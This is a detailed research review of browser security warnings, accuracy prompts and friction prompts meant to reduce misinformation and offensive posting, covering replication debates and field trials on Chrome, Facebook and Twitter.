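Even with so few HTTP pages left, a warning for each one would interrupt about 1 in 50 page visits, or two a day for someone who opened 100 pages. To limit the number of warnings, Google set Chrome not to repeat them for insecure sites that the user visits regularly. Chrome also doesn't warn about private addresses, such as a home router's settings page, because an attacker would have to be on the same local network to exploit them. Google also contacted the companies responsible for the most HTTP traffic and encouraged them to switch to HTTPS.

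Google tested the setting on a small percentage of Chrome users. The median user saw fewer than one warning a week, and the user at the 95th percentile saw fewer than three.

On 21 October 2026, DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues announced in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (2026) that the setting was now on by default for all users, as planned. They explained that users could miss Chrome's older "Not Secure" label, a passive warning in the address bar. The label also appeared only after the connection had exposed the user's data.

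*Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports Google's early figures from the rollout. In a given week, nearly 95% of desktop users see no HTTP warnings, and fewer than 1% see three or more. Warning rates are even lower on mobile devices. After a user approves a site, Chrome warns her about it again only if she has not visited it for at least two weeks.

By comparison, the students in the phone experiment saw about 24 warnings in a five-day week. Chrome users should habituate to the HTTP warning much more slowly, although Vance and colleagues did not test warnings that appear weeks apart. Google's figures show only how often the warning appears and don't measure how often people heed it.

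False alarms are still a problem, because a site without encryption is vulnerable but usually not under attack. A user who approves five such sites in a year and has no trouble may reasonably decide to ignore the warning. Limiting repeat warnings also creates a risk, because if an attacker tampers with a site she approved last week, Chrome will not ask her again before opening it.

Chrome also has no control over most of the other messages that people dismiss every day. *The Fog of Warnings* describes an online experiment in which people habituated to a frequent non-security notification and then paid less attention to a security warning that they saw only once. People can therefore pay less attention to a rare warning if it looks like a message they see often. This may have happened with the Internet Explorer warning in the shopping experiment. Security warnings may hold people's attention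 better if they look different from everyday pop-ups.

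## Do accuracy prompts improve what people share, and have the results replicated?

In surveys, accuracy prompts make people slightly less willing to share false headlines. Other research teams have mostly found an effect in the same direction, but smaller than in the first studies. The reason the prompts work is less certain.

A platform can use accuracy prompts without knowing which posts are false, but the prompts rely on people's own ability to judge.

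### Sharing without believing

There is good evidence that people share headlines they would not believe if they thought about them. In *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online* (2021), Pennycook, Epstein and colleagues showed 1,015 Americans 36 headlines from social media, half true and half false. Some judged each headline's accuracy, and others said whether they would consider sharing it.

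People rated true headlines as accurate 56 percentage points more often than false ones, but they were only 6 points more willing to share them. Their willingness to share depended more on whether the headline suited their own political side, which made a difference of 19 points. For example, 51% of Republicans said they would consider sharing a false headline about the arrest of over 500 "migrant caravaners" with suicide vests, though only 16% rated it as accurate.

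Pennycook and colleagues favour the inattention account of why people share false headlines. They argue that most people can often tell true from false and would rather share the truth, but social media draws their attention to other things, such as pleasing their followers. *Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy* (Pennycook and Rand, 2022) quotes Donald Trump on how retweets cause trouble: "You see something that looks good and you don't investigate it." Other possible explanations are that people are confused about what is true, or that they care more about supporting their side than about the truth.

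These explanations lead to different predictions about a reminder to consider accuracy. Someone who knowingly puts party before truth will probably ignore it, and someone who is confused will probably still believe the false headline. A reminder should mainly change what people share if they were not thinking about truth.

To estimate how much each cause contributes, the researchers ran a further experiment with 710 people. One group judged the accuracy of each headline just before deciding whether to share it, and another group made no such judgements. Judging accuracy first reduced the sharing of false headlines by 51%, so the researchers attributed that portion of the sharing to inattention. They attributed 33% to confusion, because people had just rated those headlines as accurate, and 16% to preference, because people shared those headlines after rating them as false. The figure for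 inattention may be too high, because some people who had just called a headline false may have been embarrassed to say they would share it anyway.

### The standard experiment

Most experiments use a subtler prompt. Pennycook, McPhetres and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media*, tested one on 856 American adults in March 2020. They asked participants to rate, from 1 to 6, how likely they would be to share each of 30 headlines about COVID-19, 15 true and 15 false. The treatment group first rated the accuracy of a single headline unrelated to COVID-19, which the researchers presented as a pretest so that people would not guess its purpose. The control group skipped this step.

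Participants see the prompt once, before the series of headlines, so several minutes may have passed by the time they reach the thirtieth. The experiment therefore tests a brief reminder, which is weaker than a message attached to every decision.

The main measure was sharing discernment, the percentage of true headlines a participant would share minus the percentage of false ones. A participant who would share 9 of the 15 true headlines (60%) and 3 of the 15 false ones (20%) scores 40 points. One who would share 9 true headlines and 12 false ones (80%) scores −20 points.

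The real groups differed much less than this. The control group was barely more willing to share true headlines than false ones. This gap, called discernment, was 2.8 times as large in the prompted group, which the researchers describe as nearly tripling. The prompt added 3.9 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Together, these figures imply a rise from about 2 points to about 6.

The 2021 article reports similar experiments with political headlines. In two of them, with 727 and 780 people, discernment was 2.0 and 2.4 times as high in the prompted group. Prompted people were less willing to share false headlines and about as willing to share true ones. In another experiment, with 1,268 people, one group first rated how funny a headline was. This made no difference to what they would share, so the improvement seems to come from thinking about accuracy and not from rating a headline.

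### An independent replication

Roozenbeek, Freeman and van der Linden (2021), in *How Accurate Are Accuracy-Nudge Interventions?*, repeated the COVID-19 experiment as part of a large programme that checks published findings. They decided in advance that if a first round of 701 people showed no effect, they would recruit 882 more and analyse everyone together. The first round had a 90% chance of detecting an effect three-quarters the size of the original.

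The first round showed no clear effect. Discernment was 0.5 points higher in the prompted group (p = .67), and chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about two times in three if the prompt did nothing. Among all 1,583 participants, the difference was 1.5 points, which was statistically significant at the usual .05 threshold (p = .017).

Testing the data twice makes a false positive more likely, and the researchers did not correct for this. A simple correction would halve the significance threshold to .025. The main result would still be significant, but a second version of the same analysis (p = .026) would not. In another test, the data were only 1.7 times as likely if the prompt improved discernment as if it did not, which the researchers call weak evidence.

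Roozenbeek and colleagues put the effect at about half the original, because discernment was 1.4 times as high with the prompt as without it, compared with 2.8 times in the original study. Measured in points, the effect was less than two-fifths of the original (1.5 versus 3.9). The replication took place later in the pandemic, when people may have become more alert to false claims about COVID-19, and the researchers had to replace some outdated headlines.

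The original study and the replication also differed in how the prompt affected sharing. Before the original study, Pennycook and colleagues had registered a prediction that the prompt would make people less willing to share false headlines. Roozenbeek and colleagues point out that the published improvement came instead from greater willingness to share true ones. In the replication, willingness to share false headlines fell by 3 points, as predicted. Willingness to share true ones fell by 1.5 points, though this could be due to chance. Discernment improved in both studies, but other people see fewer false headlines only if the sharing of those headlines falls.

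### Twenty experiments together

A small effect can easily appear in one experiment but not the next, so it helps to combine many experiments in a meta-analysis. *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach for reducing the spread of misinformation* (2022) combines 20 experiments that Pennycook's group completed between 2017 and 2020, with 26,863 participants in total.

On a scale from 0 to 100, average willingness to share false headlines was 34.1 without a prompt and 30.9 with one. For true headlines it was 39.6 without a prompt and 40.4 with one. Discernment, the difference between true and false headlines, therefore rose from 5.5 to 9.5 points. The same result can be reported as a 72% increase in discernment, a 10% fall in willingness to share false headlines, or a fall of about 3 points in that willingness.

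The group included all its relevant experiments, successful or not, and analysed them in the same way. This should keep the average from being inflated by the usual tendency to publish only positive results. But all the experiments came from this one group and used American participants. The effect was also larger among workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, than in samples that better resembled the American population. The group calls the effects "modest in size".

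In eight of the experiments, the researchers checked whether people were reading carefully. Among the third of participants who failed most of these checks, the prompt had no clear effect, perhaps because many of them never took it in. Roozenbeek and colleagues, by contrast, found no clear effect among people who passed every check, but only about 440 people did so, too few to detect a small effect reliably.

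### Republicans and Democrats

Critics also doubted that the prompts work on American conservatives. In the replication, the prompt had a clear effect among Democrats but not among Republicans, although the difference between the parties could have been due to chance. In 2022, a group led by Sander van der Linden, who co-authored the replication, wrote to the journal that the prompts had "little to no effect" on Republicans. Pennycook disagreed. He argued that if the claim were true, it would be doubtful whether platforms could use the prompts on a large scale, since much of the misinformation researchers study in the United States is right-wing.

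The two groups agreed to settle the question through an adversarial collaboration, in which researchers who disagree carry out a test together (Fleischman, 2024, *Collaboration finds accuracy 'nudges' decrease misinformation-sharing on both sides of the political aisle*). For the resulting paper, *On the Efficacy of Accuracy Prompts Across Partisan Lines* (Martel et al., 2024), they analysed in 70 different ways the data from 21 experiments with 27,828 people, varying, for example, how they defined a conservative and which participants they left out.

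The prompts improved discernment among Republicans or conservatives in all 70 analyses, so van der Linden's team had to give up the idea that the prompts might not work for them at all. But the prompts worked significantly better for Democrats in half of the analyses. Van der Linden's team had named the single-headline prompt as a critical test, and the gap between the parties appeared in that test as they had predicted. Pennycook's team gave weight to all 70 analyses, in which the gap was inconsistent.

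Depending on the analysis, the prompts cut the sharing of falsehoods by 3.3% to 14.6% among Republicans and by 7.6% to 19.1% among Democrats. Pennycook told Fleischman that "we did not really come to an agreement" on whether the effect is smaller for Republicans.

The 70 analyses draw on the same experiments, so they don't count as 70 separate confirmations. Many of those experiments were probably also in the 2022 meta-analysis, which covers almost as many people. The collaboration is a good check on how each side interpreted the data, but it adds little new evidence that the prompts work.

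### Results from other countries

Arechar, Allen and colleagues ran the largest test outside the United States, an experiment on COVID-19 misinformation with 34,286 people in 16 countries. They report in *Understanding and combatting misinformation across 16 countries on six continents* (2023) that accuracy prompts reduced the sharing of misinformation.

Smaller experiments have given less consistent results. In early 2021, 1,049 people in Kyrgyzstan took part in a version of the COVID-19 experiment, with headlines in Kyrgyz or Russian. The prompt had no statistically clear effect. Later that year, the same researchers tested 703 people in India and 829 in the United States. In both countries the prompt seemed to reduce willingness to share some false headlines, but the result depended on the topic and the statistical test.

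The results differ less than these verdicts suggest. The table below shows how much the average answers, converted to a scale from 0 to 100, changed with a prompt. The figures for 2021 cover general headlines about COVID-19.

| Participants | False headlines | True headlines | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pennycook's group, 20 American experiments | −3.2 | +0.8 | +4.0 |
| Roozenbeek and colleagues, United States | −3.0 | −1.5 | +1.5 |
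| United States, 2021 | −3.0 | −0.6 | +2.4 |
| India, 2021 | −3.4 | −2.2 | +1.2 |
| Kyrgyzstan, 2021 | −1.8 | −1.0 | +0.8 |

Willingness to share false headlines fell everywhere, usually by about 3 points. Even the result from Kyrgyzstan does not rule out an effect of that size, because its margin of error is wide. The direction of the effect has therefore replicated fairly well.

The size of the effect has not replicated. In all four samples that other teams recruited, willingness to share true headlines also fell slightly, so in three of them discernment rose less than half as much as in the American meta-analysis. None of these declines is statistically clear on its own, but together they suggest that a prompt may make people slightly more reluctant to share anything.

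People in the 2021 samples also shared more discerningly to begin with. Without a prompt, their discernment was between 14 and 20 points, compared with 5.5 in the American meta-analysis. The meta-analysis found that prompts help less when people already share more discerningly.

Chan, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *A cross-national examination of the effects of accuracy nudges and content veracity labels*, tested accuracy prompts in the United Kingdom, the United States and Hong Kong. Participants saw five true and five false posts. The researchers labelled two of the true posts "True" and two of the false posts "False". The prompt alone had no effect on what people believed or were willing to share, but the prompt combined with a "False" label reduced belief in false posts and willingness to share them.

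One explanation is that the prompt made people notice the label, which told them something they could not work out for themselves. But the experiment may underestimate the effect of a prompt alone. Participants rated the accuracy of the posts and said whether they would share them, and giving these ratings may have acted as an accuracy prompt for the control group too.

Most of these experiments show people as many false headlines as true ones, so they poorly represent feeds where false posts are rare. *Nudge-based misinformation interventions are effective in information environments with low misinformation prevalence* suggests that prompts can still work in such feeds. However, the researchers used a stronger message than usual, which told people that most American adults think it very important to share only accurate content and asked them directly to consider accuracy.

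### Attention or habit?

If the inattention account is right, a prompt should most affect the sharing of headlines that people would doubt if they thought about them. This pattern has replicated better than the size of the effect. In the original COVID-19 experiment, the less accurate a headline seemed, the more the prompt reduced people's willingness to share it, with a correlation of .76 (where 1 is a perfect match). The correlation was .57 in the replication and averaged .77 across the 15 experiments in the meta-analysis where it could be measured.

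*Developing an accuracy-prompt toolkit to reduce COVID-19 misinformation online* (2021) adds evidence that prompts work without teaching people anything. The researchers compared several prompts in a survey of 9,070 Americans. Discernment rose by about 3 points whether people rated one unrelated headline, were asked how important it was to them to share only accurate news, or were given four tips for spotting false stories. If people had learned much from the tips, they should have improved more than those who rated a single headline.

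Rating a series of headlines, with feedback after each answer, raised discernment by about 6 points. People may have learned from the feedback, or they may only have received a stronger reminder. Telling people that most others cared about accuracy had no clear effect on its own.

A reminder about accuracy may also do little when people share something for reasons other than its accuracy. *Accuracy nudges are not effective against non-harmful deepfakes* (2024) reports an experiment with 525 people. A prompt reduced their willingness to share a false headline but had no clear effect on their willingness to share a harmless deepfake, a realistic fake video made with AI. People may share such a video as entertainment, whether or not it is real. But the experiment used only one false headline and one deepfake, so the difference could be due to those items.

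Ceylan, Anderson and Wood argue in *Sharing of misinformation is habitual, not just lazy or biased* (2023) that many people share news out of habit. As in the inattention account, these people share without considering whether the news is true. On this rival account, however, a reminder should do little to stop a strong habit, so prompts would fail on the people who spread the most misinformation.

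In one study by Ceylan and colleagues, 839 people rated the accuracy of 16 headlines and said which they would share. Half rated all the headlines for accuracy first, and the other half did the tasks in the opposite order. People with stronger sharing habits were less discerning. The researchers concluded that considering accuracy did not deter habitual sharers.

Clearer Thinking's *Report #12* (2025), a re-evaluation of that study, disputes the conclusion. In the original analysis, people who rated accuracy first were more discerning on average, and there was no clear sign that the benefit depended on habit. If the prompt improves everyone's discernment by the same amount, it helps habitual sharers even though they remain less discerning than other people.

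The re-evaluation also found many errors. One of the four questions meant to measure the habit of sharing news asked about reading it instead. The paper compared people with strong habits to people with "weak" ones, but it defined "weak" as a score of 0.87 or less on a scale that starts at 1, so nobody could have been in the weak group.

The paper's measure of discernment may also have exaggerated the difference between habitual sharers and others. Suppose a habitual sharer shares 5 of 8 true headlines and 4 of 8 false ones, while an occasional sharer shares 2 of the true ones and 1 of the false ones. Each has a discernment of 12.5 percentage points, because each shares one more true headline than false. But the paper compares odds. The habitual sharer's odds of sharing are 5 to 3 for true headlines and 4 to 4 for false ones, an odds ratio of about 1.7. The occasional sharer's odds are 2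 to 6 and 1 to 7, a ratio of about 2.3, so she appears more discerning.

Ceylan and colleagues dispute how serious these problems are. They say that their results hold without the faulty question and that they have found the same pattern many times, including in later research with better checks on participants. Clearer Thinking did not run a new experiment, so habit may still explain a good deal of sharing. But the disputed study gives little reason to think that prompts fail on habitual sharers.

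The case for inattention also has a weakness. People who have just rated a headline's accuracy may suspect that the researchers care about accuracy, and give answers that make them look good. This could also explain why prompts have the most effect on implausible headlines, since those are the most embarrassing to share. Disguising the prompt as a pretest makes this less likely, but counting what people actually post is a better test.

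## How long does an accuracy prompt work on a real platform?

A single accuracy prompt slightly reduces the sharing of misinformation in the hour after someone sees the prompt. Prompts that appeared several times a day kept working for the 8 to 22 days that researchers ran them. Nobody has measured how quickly the effect of one prompt wears off on a real platform.

Most of the experiments described so far asked people what they would share. But in a field experiment in their 2021 article, Pennycook, Epstein and colleagues sent private messages to Twitter (now X) users who had shared links to Breitbart or Infowars, two far-right sites that fact-checkers rate as untrustworthy. The messages asked them how accurate a headline was, and the users then shared news from better sources. A platform would probably not deliver prompts by private message, however. In *Reducing misinformation sharing at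 scale using digital accuracy prompt ads*, Lin, Garro and colleagues (2024) used ordinary advertising slots instead, in two much larger trials on Facebook and Twitter.

### One prompt on Facebook

A research team at Meta, which owns Facebook, ran the first trial in the United States in January and February 2023. It included 33,043,471 people. Most were ordinary users, but the team added about 350,000 who had repeatedly shared posts that fact-checkers labelled as misinformation.

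For a randomly chosen half of these people, accuracy prompts replaced an average of 3.2 ordinary ads over three weeks. One group saw tips for thinking critically before sharing, and another saw a nine-second video that encouraged them to "check for accuracy". A third group saw one of three prompts chosen at random: the tips, a poll about the importance of accuracy, or a message that 88% of Americans want the news they read online to be accurate.

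The team counted a post as misinformation if professional fact-checkers, a panel of Facebook users or Facebook's classifier had flagged it. This let the team assess every post, including those without a link to a news site. The main measure was whether a person shared any misinformation in the hour after the first prompt. For the control group, the hour began when an ordinary ad appeared in the same slot.

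In the week before the trial, 93.5% of people had shared no misinformation, and the prompt had no detectable effect on them. Among the 6.5% who had shared some, the prompt cut the chance of sharing misinformation in the next hour by 2.6%. It did not clearly change how many other posts they shared.

This is much smaller than the 10% fall in the American survey experiments. People can scroll past an ad without reading it, and any mistakes in classifying posts make the two groups look more alike. When a prompted user does not share a false post, her friends in the control group are also less likely to see it and pass it on.

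### How many prompts does it take to stop one person?

Among people in the Facebook trial who had recently shared misinformation, 2.190% of the control group (23,318 of 1,064,781) shared it again within the hour, compared with 2.133% of the prompted group (22,684 of 1,063,530). The difference is 0.057 percentage points.

About 1,750 recent sharers must see a prompt to stop one of them from sharing misinformation in that hour (1 divided by 0.00057). Given the margin of error, the true number could be from about 1,000 to 5,600. If Facebook showed the prompt to everyone, it would have to reach about 26,000 people to stop one, because most of them would not have shared misinformation anyway.

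But a platform can reach many people. The trial included 2.13 million recent sharers. If all of them saw a prompt, about 1,200 fewer would share misinformation in the next hour, though about 45,000 still would. Some of the 1,200 might still share it later that day.

When a prompt stops someone from sharing a post, it may also prevent further shares. The person's friends do not see the post, so they cannot pass it on, and Facebook's ranking system is less likely to show it to more people. Lin and colleagues think these effects could make a small change in individual behavior matter more, but they did not measure the effects.

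The price depends on who runs the ads. In *Follow Nudges without Budges*, Kurek, Budak and colleagues (2025) bought ads on X that encouraged people to follow reliable health accounts, paying $978 to show them 28,582 times. At about 3.4 cents each, 1,750 prompts would cost about $60, which is expensive for getting one person to hold back for one hour. A platform could show prompts in its own advertising slots, but it would lose the money those slots normally earn.

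### After the first hour

Over the full three weeks, the Facebook trial found no clear difference between the two groups, but its main measure was unlikely to reveal one. It counted anyone who shared misinformation at least once, and about 72.5% of the recent sharers in each group did so. Someone who held back after a prompt would therefore usually still count as a sharer.

The number of misinformation posts is a more sensitive measure. Recent sharers in the prompted group shared about 0.2% fewer, with a margin of error from 0.5% fewer to 0.1% more. If each prompt reduced a person's sharing by 3% for a whole day, then with 3.2 prompts in 21 days the effect would be active about 15% of the time, and total sharing would fall by a little under 0.5%. That is about the largest fall that fits the data. A prompt is therefore unlikely to work for much longer than a day, but the effect could last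 several hours.

Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues (2025), in *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*, warn that choosing a time window arbitrarily can make noise look like a finding. They ran ad campaigns on Twitter using a video about emotional manipulation rather than an accuracy prompt. At most about 7.5% of the users they targeted saw the video, so they had little chance of detecting a real effect. They still found statistically significant differences, but these changed or even reversed when they looked at a different number of hours.

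One hour was a reasonable window for the Facebook trial because it roughly covers the browsing session in which the prompt appeared. But Lin and colleagues describe registering their plans in advance only for the Twitter experiments, and they report Facebook results only for one hour and three weeks. Results for 3, 6 and 24 hours would show whether the effect declines steadily, as a real effect probably would.

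Survey experiments offer some evidence about the first few minutes after a prompt. In their replication of the COVID-19 experiment, Roozenbeek and colleagues tested whether the prompt had less effect on later headlines. The decline narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .052), and there was some sign that the effect was concentrated in the first few headlines.

Pennycook and Rand (2022) did the same check in *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach*, with 10,236 people in eight experiments of 20 to 30 headlines each. The prompt improved discernment by 6.5 points on the first four headlines and 4.5 points on the rest, with no clear decline after the fourth. The effect may therefore weaken after the first few headlines and then hold fairly steady for the rest of a short survey. These experiments cannot show what happens when people close the app and return later.

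### Feeds with few false posts

How long a prompt's effect lasts matters more when false posts are rare. Someone who rates 15 false headlines right after a prompt has 15 chances to benefit from it. On a real platform, she may see no false posts until it has worn off.

Two experiments used simulated feeds in which people could scroll and share, like or ignore each post. In *Examining accuracy-prompt efficacy in combination with using colored borders*, 1,524 American social media users saw a feed in which most posts were not news. Those who first rated the accuracy of one headline shared 8.8% less false news than the control group, and their discernment was 1.7 percentage points higher (p = .05). The prompt had no clear effect on their sharing of social posts, such as those a friend might write. This matters because platforms would be reluctant to use a prompt that made people less active in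 general.

The researchers also put purple borders around news posts to show people where accuracy was relevant. The borders drew attention to all news, true and false, and people shared and liked more of both. The borders did not make the prompt work better.

The other experiment, mentioned earlier for its unusually strong prompt, varied how much of the feed was false. Its 1,387 American participants saw one of three feeds:

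| False headlines | True headlines | Social posts | Share of feed that was false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 0 | 50% |
| 10 | 40 | 0 | 20% |
| 10 | 40 | 30 | 12.5% |

Across all three feeds, prompted people shared fewer false headlines and about as many true ones. The prompt clearly improved discernment in two of the feeds, but its effect was less certain in the first. The researchers had expected it to work best there, because people would meet many false headlines while the prompt was still fresh. The differences between feeds could be due to chance, or a feed full of false headlines may remind people about accuracy without any prompt.

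This is encouraging, but the feeds had only 50 or 80 posts, and the prompt came just before them. In the two feeds with fewer false headlines, the prompt's effect on sharing them seemed to shrink towards the end. In the feed that was 12.5% false, little of the effect remained by then. The experiment was too small to tell whether this decline was real. Many real feeds contain an even smaller share of false posts.

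### Three prompts a day on Twitter

If a prompt's effect fades within hours, a platform could show prompts more often. An academic team tested this on Twitter between October 2021 and April 2022. Unlike Meta's researchers, the team had to buy ads and rely on data that Twitter made available to outsiders. It therefore studied far fewer people, prompted them much more often and used a cruder measure of misinformation.

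The three main experiments included 75,763 active users. One group had recently linked to low-quality news sites, another had tweeted about the "deep state", and the third, mostly Canadian, had used hashtags from a protest against COVID-19 vaccine rules. People who saw the ads saw about three a day, drawn from 50 silent videos that looked different but all mentioned accuracy.

The researchers could not check every retweet, so in two of the experiments they counted links to sites that scored 0.70 or less for quality on a scale from 0 to 1. This method counts every article on a low-quality site as misinformation and misses false claims shared without a link. For the Canadian group they counted protest hashtags, which may be a better measure of support for the protest than of false claims.

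Users in the treatment group shared 3.7% less of this content than users in the control group. Only about 60% of the treatment group saw an ad. Assuming the others were unaffected, the researchers estimate a 6.3% reduction among people who saw at least one ad. When they counted links to low-quality sites in all three experiments, instead of counting hashtags for the Canadian group, the reduction across the whole treatment group was 2.4% rather than 3.7%.

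The effect was similar for Democrats and Republicans, although Republican users outnumbered Democrats by about three to one. This is some evidence against the idea that prompts don't work on conservatives.

A fourth experiment, with 81,290 less active users who had not recently shared low-quality links, found no clear effect. Across all four experiments combined, the reduction is only 0.8% and could be due to chance. Another reason for caution is that the researchers chose how to combine the results after collecting the data. Leaving out the fourth experiment is still reasonable, because the Facebook prompt also had no detectable effect on people who had not recently shared misinformation.

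The second concern is whether the prompts made people more careful about quality in particular. People's sharing of other posts did not clearly change, which suggests the prompts had this effect. But the proportion of low-quality links among all their retweets, a measure preregistered for some of the experiments, did not clearly fall.

### Would people tune out repeated prompts?

The estimated effect of the Twitter prompts stayed almost exactly constant from day to day. However, the margin of error allows for a loss of about 1.4 percentage points over a week, which would be substantial compared with the average effect of 3.7%.

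Three prompts a day could reduce sharing across the whole day even if each one works for only an hour or so. People see ads only while they are using Twitter, so three ads could cover much of the time in which they share anything. The effects may also build on each other. Pennycook and Rand found that willingness to share false headlines fell by 16.5% in survey experiments that gave people several prompts in a row, compared with 8.2% after a single rating task. These were different experiments, so the comparison is only approximate.

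Lin and colleagues used 50 videos to keep people from tuning them out, and they consider this variety critical to lasting success. Their trial did not test this, because no group saw the same video every time. The idea is plausible, since changing the look of a warning slowed habituation in the phone experiment but did not stop it. But a user who saw three videos a day could get through all 50 in 17 days.

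People may also get used to the message itself, even when the design changes. They may notice each new video, recognise it as another reminder about accuracy and scroll on. No trial has lasted long enough to test for this, as the longest Twitter experiment ran for 22 days.

Researchers also do not know whether regular prompting builds a habit of checking that lasts after the prompts stop. In the Canadian experiment, the team planned to analyze what people shared after the campaign ended but did not do so. A lasting effect would mean that the prompts worked partly as training, but a platform would have to keep showing them indefinitely if the effect disappeared within a day.

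Outside researchers would now find it harder to answer these questions. In February 2025, Kurek and colleagues could not fully measure how many people followed the two accounts in their ads, because X had restricted access to its data. They had to ask the two account holders for their follower lists, and one refused. A new version of the Twitter trial would need much more data, since it would have to collect the posts of tens of thousands of users.

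## What changes when a platform makes people pause before sharing or posting?

Unlike accuracy prompts, friction prompts put an obstacle in the user's way. They usually make people share less of whatever they cover. They improve what people share only if they stop more bad posts than good ones, and some do this much better than others.

### Delay, information and cost

An extra step before sharing or posting may give angry users time to calm down, tell users something they did not know about the post, or be enough of a nuisance that they give up. Most prompts combine delay, information and inconvenience, but each should produce a different pattern in the data.

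If a pause works by letting an impulse pass, it should help even without a message. It should mainly stop posts that people would regret, so people should delete fewer posts afterwards. It could work without changing whether they think a post is true.

If a prompt works mainly by informing people, its message should have a larger effect than the delay. People should find the post less believable and like it less often, even though the prompt does not slow down liking. They should share accurate posts about as often as before.

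If pauses reduce sharing because they add effort, sharing of true and false posts should fall by about the same proportion, and each extra step should reduce it further. This is a poor trade-off where falsehoods are rare. If 5 of every 100 shares are false, a pause that cuts all sharing by a fifth prevents one false share and 19 true ones.

### Four obstacles compared

*Curtailing False News, Amplifying Truth* (Guriev, Henry and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 3,501 Twitter users during the 2022 American midterm elections. Participants saw two true and two false political tweets, including a false claim that the Supreme Court had voted to ban condoms. They could share one of the four on their own account, or none. With no extra step before sharing, 28.0% chose to share a false tweet and 29.7% a true one. The table shows the change in these figures, in percentage points, when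 people had to go through an extra step first.

| Step before sharing | False tweets | True tweets |
|---|---|---|
| An extra click to confirm | −3.6 | No clear change |
| A warning that a lot of false news is circulating | −11.5 | +8.1 |
| An offer of fact-checks on the two false tweets | −13.6 | −7.8 |
| Rating the accuracy and political slant of all four tweets | −14.1 | No clear change |

The extra click had the smallest effect on false tweets, so a brief delay seems to do little by itself. Information did not explain much either, since the offer of fact-checks made the false tweets seem only slightly less likely to be true.

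Guriev and colleagues then used these results to fit a mathematical model of why people share. In the model, almost none of any prompt's effect comes from changed beliefs. Each prompt makes people think more about their reputation for sharing accurate news, which reduces false sharing and increases true sharing. Each prompt also makes sharing take more time and effort, which reduces both. Fact-checks add more time and effort than a one-line warning, which would explain why they reduced the sharing of true tweets. This account is close to the inattention explanation of accuracy prompts, because the warning gave no facts about any particular tweet.

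The rise in true sharing after the warning may not carry over to a real platform. Participants could choose only one tweet, so someone who decided against a false one might pick a true one instead. On Twitter, that person could have shared both even without the warning. The main results are also based only on the first click. In the group without an obstacle, 57.7% chose a tweet to share, but only 11.3% completed the two further clicks needed to post it. Those clicks may have put people off, or many may never have meant to post anything.

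### Explaining how you know

Fazio (2020), in *Pausing to consider why a headline is true or false*, tested a more demanding task on 501 people recruited through Mechanical Turk. Participants rated from 1 to 6 how likely they would be to share each of 24 political headlines, half of them true. Before each rating, about half the participants had to explain how they knew the headline was true or false.

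People who gave explanations were less willing on average to share false headlines (1.79) than people who did not (2.11). Average willingness to share true headlines was almost the same in both groups (2.20 and 2.17). Among people who gave explanations, 39% said they were likely to share at least one false headline, compared with 57% of those who did not.

A platform would want this selective pattern, but the experiment could not measure how much the effort of writing an explanation would discourage sharing. Participants had to write one whether or not they wanted to share the headline. On a real platform, users could avoid writing by not sharing, and they might well do so with true stories too.

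Fazio suggests that explaining may lead people to consult what they already know, slow them down or remind them that accuracy matters. The experiment cannot separate these possibilities. Adding a group that waited just as long without writing would have shown how much the delay contributed.

The task also worked less well on headlines that people had seen earlier in the experiment. It lowered willingness to share false headlines by 0.42 points when they were new and by 0.22 when they were familiar. This may be because familiar claims tend to seem truer. If so, the task would be weakest against the falsehoods that spread most widely, since many users have already seen them.

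### Reading or commenting before retweeting

In June 2020 Twitter began asking some Android users to open an article before they retweeted it (Wagner 2020, *Read before you RT*). Twitter announced the results that September (Neowin 2020). People opened articles 40% more often after seeing the prompt, and the number who opened an article before retweeting it rose by 33%. Some people opened the article and then decided not to retweet it.

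The company reported these figures itself and gave relative changes without the starting rates, so the absolute gains are unknown. Inquirer's *Twitter users on platform's 'read the news' prompts* mistakenly reported that 40% of users had clicked, but correctly noted that clicking on an article does not mean reading it.

Opening articles before sharing them doesn't necessarily mean people share better ones. Reading should help when a headline exaggerates a sound story, but a made-up story may fully support its headline. Some people who opened an article and then didn't retweet it may have found it poor, while others may have lost interest before returning to the tweet. Twitter could have distinguished the two by checking whether the abandoned articles were less accurate than the ones people went on to retweet.

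On 20 October 2020, two weeks before the presidential election, Twitter tried a different prompt, which encouraged people who pressed the retweet button to write a comment and post a "quote tweet" instead. Twitter (2020) reported that retweets fell by 23% and quote tweets rose by 26%, while the two combined fell by 20%. These percentages imply that quote tweets had made up about 6% of sharing, so the increase replaced few of the lost retweets.

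The comments were not very thoughtful. According to a company statement quoted by 9to5Mac, 45% of quote tweets included single-word affirmations, and 70% had fewer than 25 characters. Twitter withdrew the prompt on 16 December.

*Sharing News Left and Right* (Ershov and Morales, 2024) examined the prompt's effect on more than 160,000 tweets by American news outlets. Retweets of the outlets fell by more than 15% on average, and they fell no further for outlets where misinformation is more common. This is what one would expect if the prompt mainly made sharing take more effort. Morales summarises the research in Nieman Lab's *Can ❤️s change minds?* (2023).

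Retweets fell by over 20% for liberal outlets but only 5% for conservative ones, because conservative users changed their behaviour less. The prompt was the same for every tweet, but it shifted the political balance of the news people shared. The study compares sharing before and after the change, without a randomly chosen control group, so events around the election may have affected the exact figures.

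### Second thoughts about an offensive reply

The best evidence that a pause can be selective comes from a prompt about offensive language. *Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2021) reports a six-week experiment on 219,052 Twitter users, half of whom saw the prompt. When an algorithm flagged one of their replies to other people as offensive, Twitter showed them the text again before posting it and let them edit it, delete it or send it unchanged. Nobody saw more than two prompts a day.

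Users sent 69% of the prompted replies unchanged, cancelled 9% and revised 22%. In a sample of 100 revised replies, 37 became less offensive, 60 were just as offensive and 3 became more offensive. Some users only replaced letters in a swear word with asterisks. Altogether, users cancelled or toned down about 17% of prompted replies.

Over the six weeks, users in the prompted group sent an average of 5.80 offensive replies, 6.4% fewer than the control group's 6.20. The total number of replies did not clearly change. A prompt that worked mainly by making replies take more effort to send could also produce this result, because it appeared only on offensive replies. The algorithm largely determined which replies were affected. In a check before the experiment, most of the human raters agreed with it on 95% of the replies it flagged.

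The overall effect is much smaller than the 17%, partly because the prompts missed many offensive replies. Users each saw only about two prompts over the six weeks but sent about six offensive replies.

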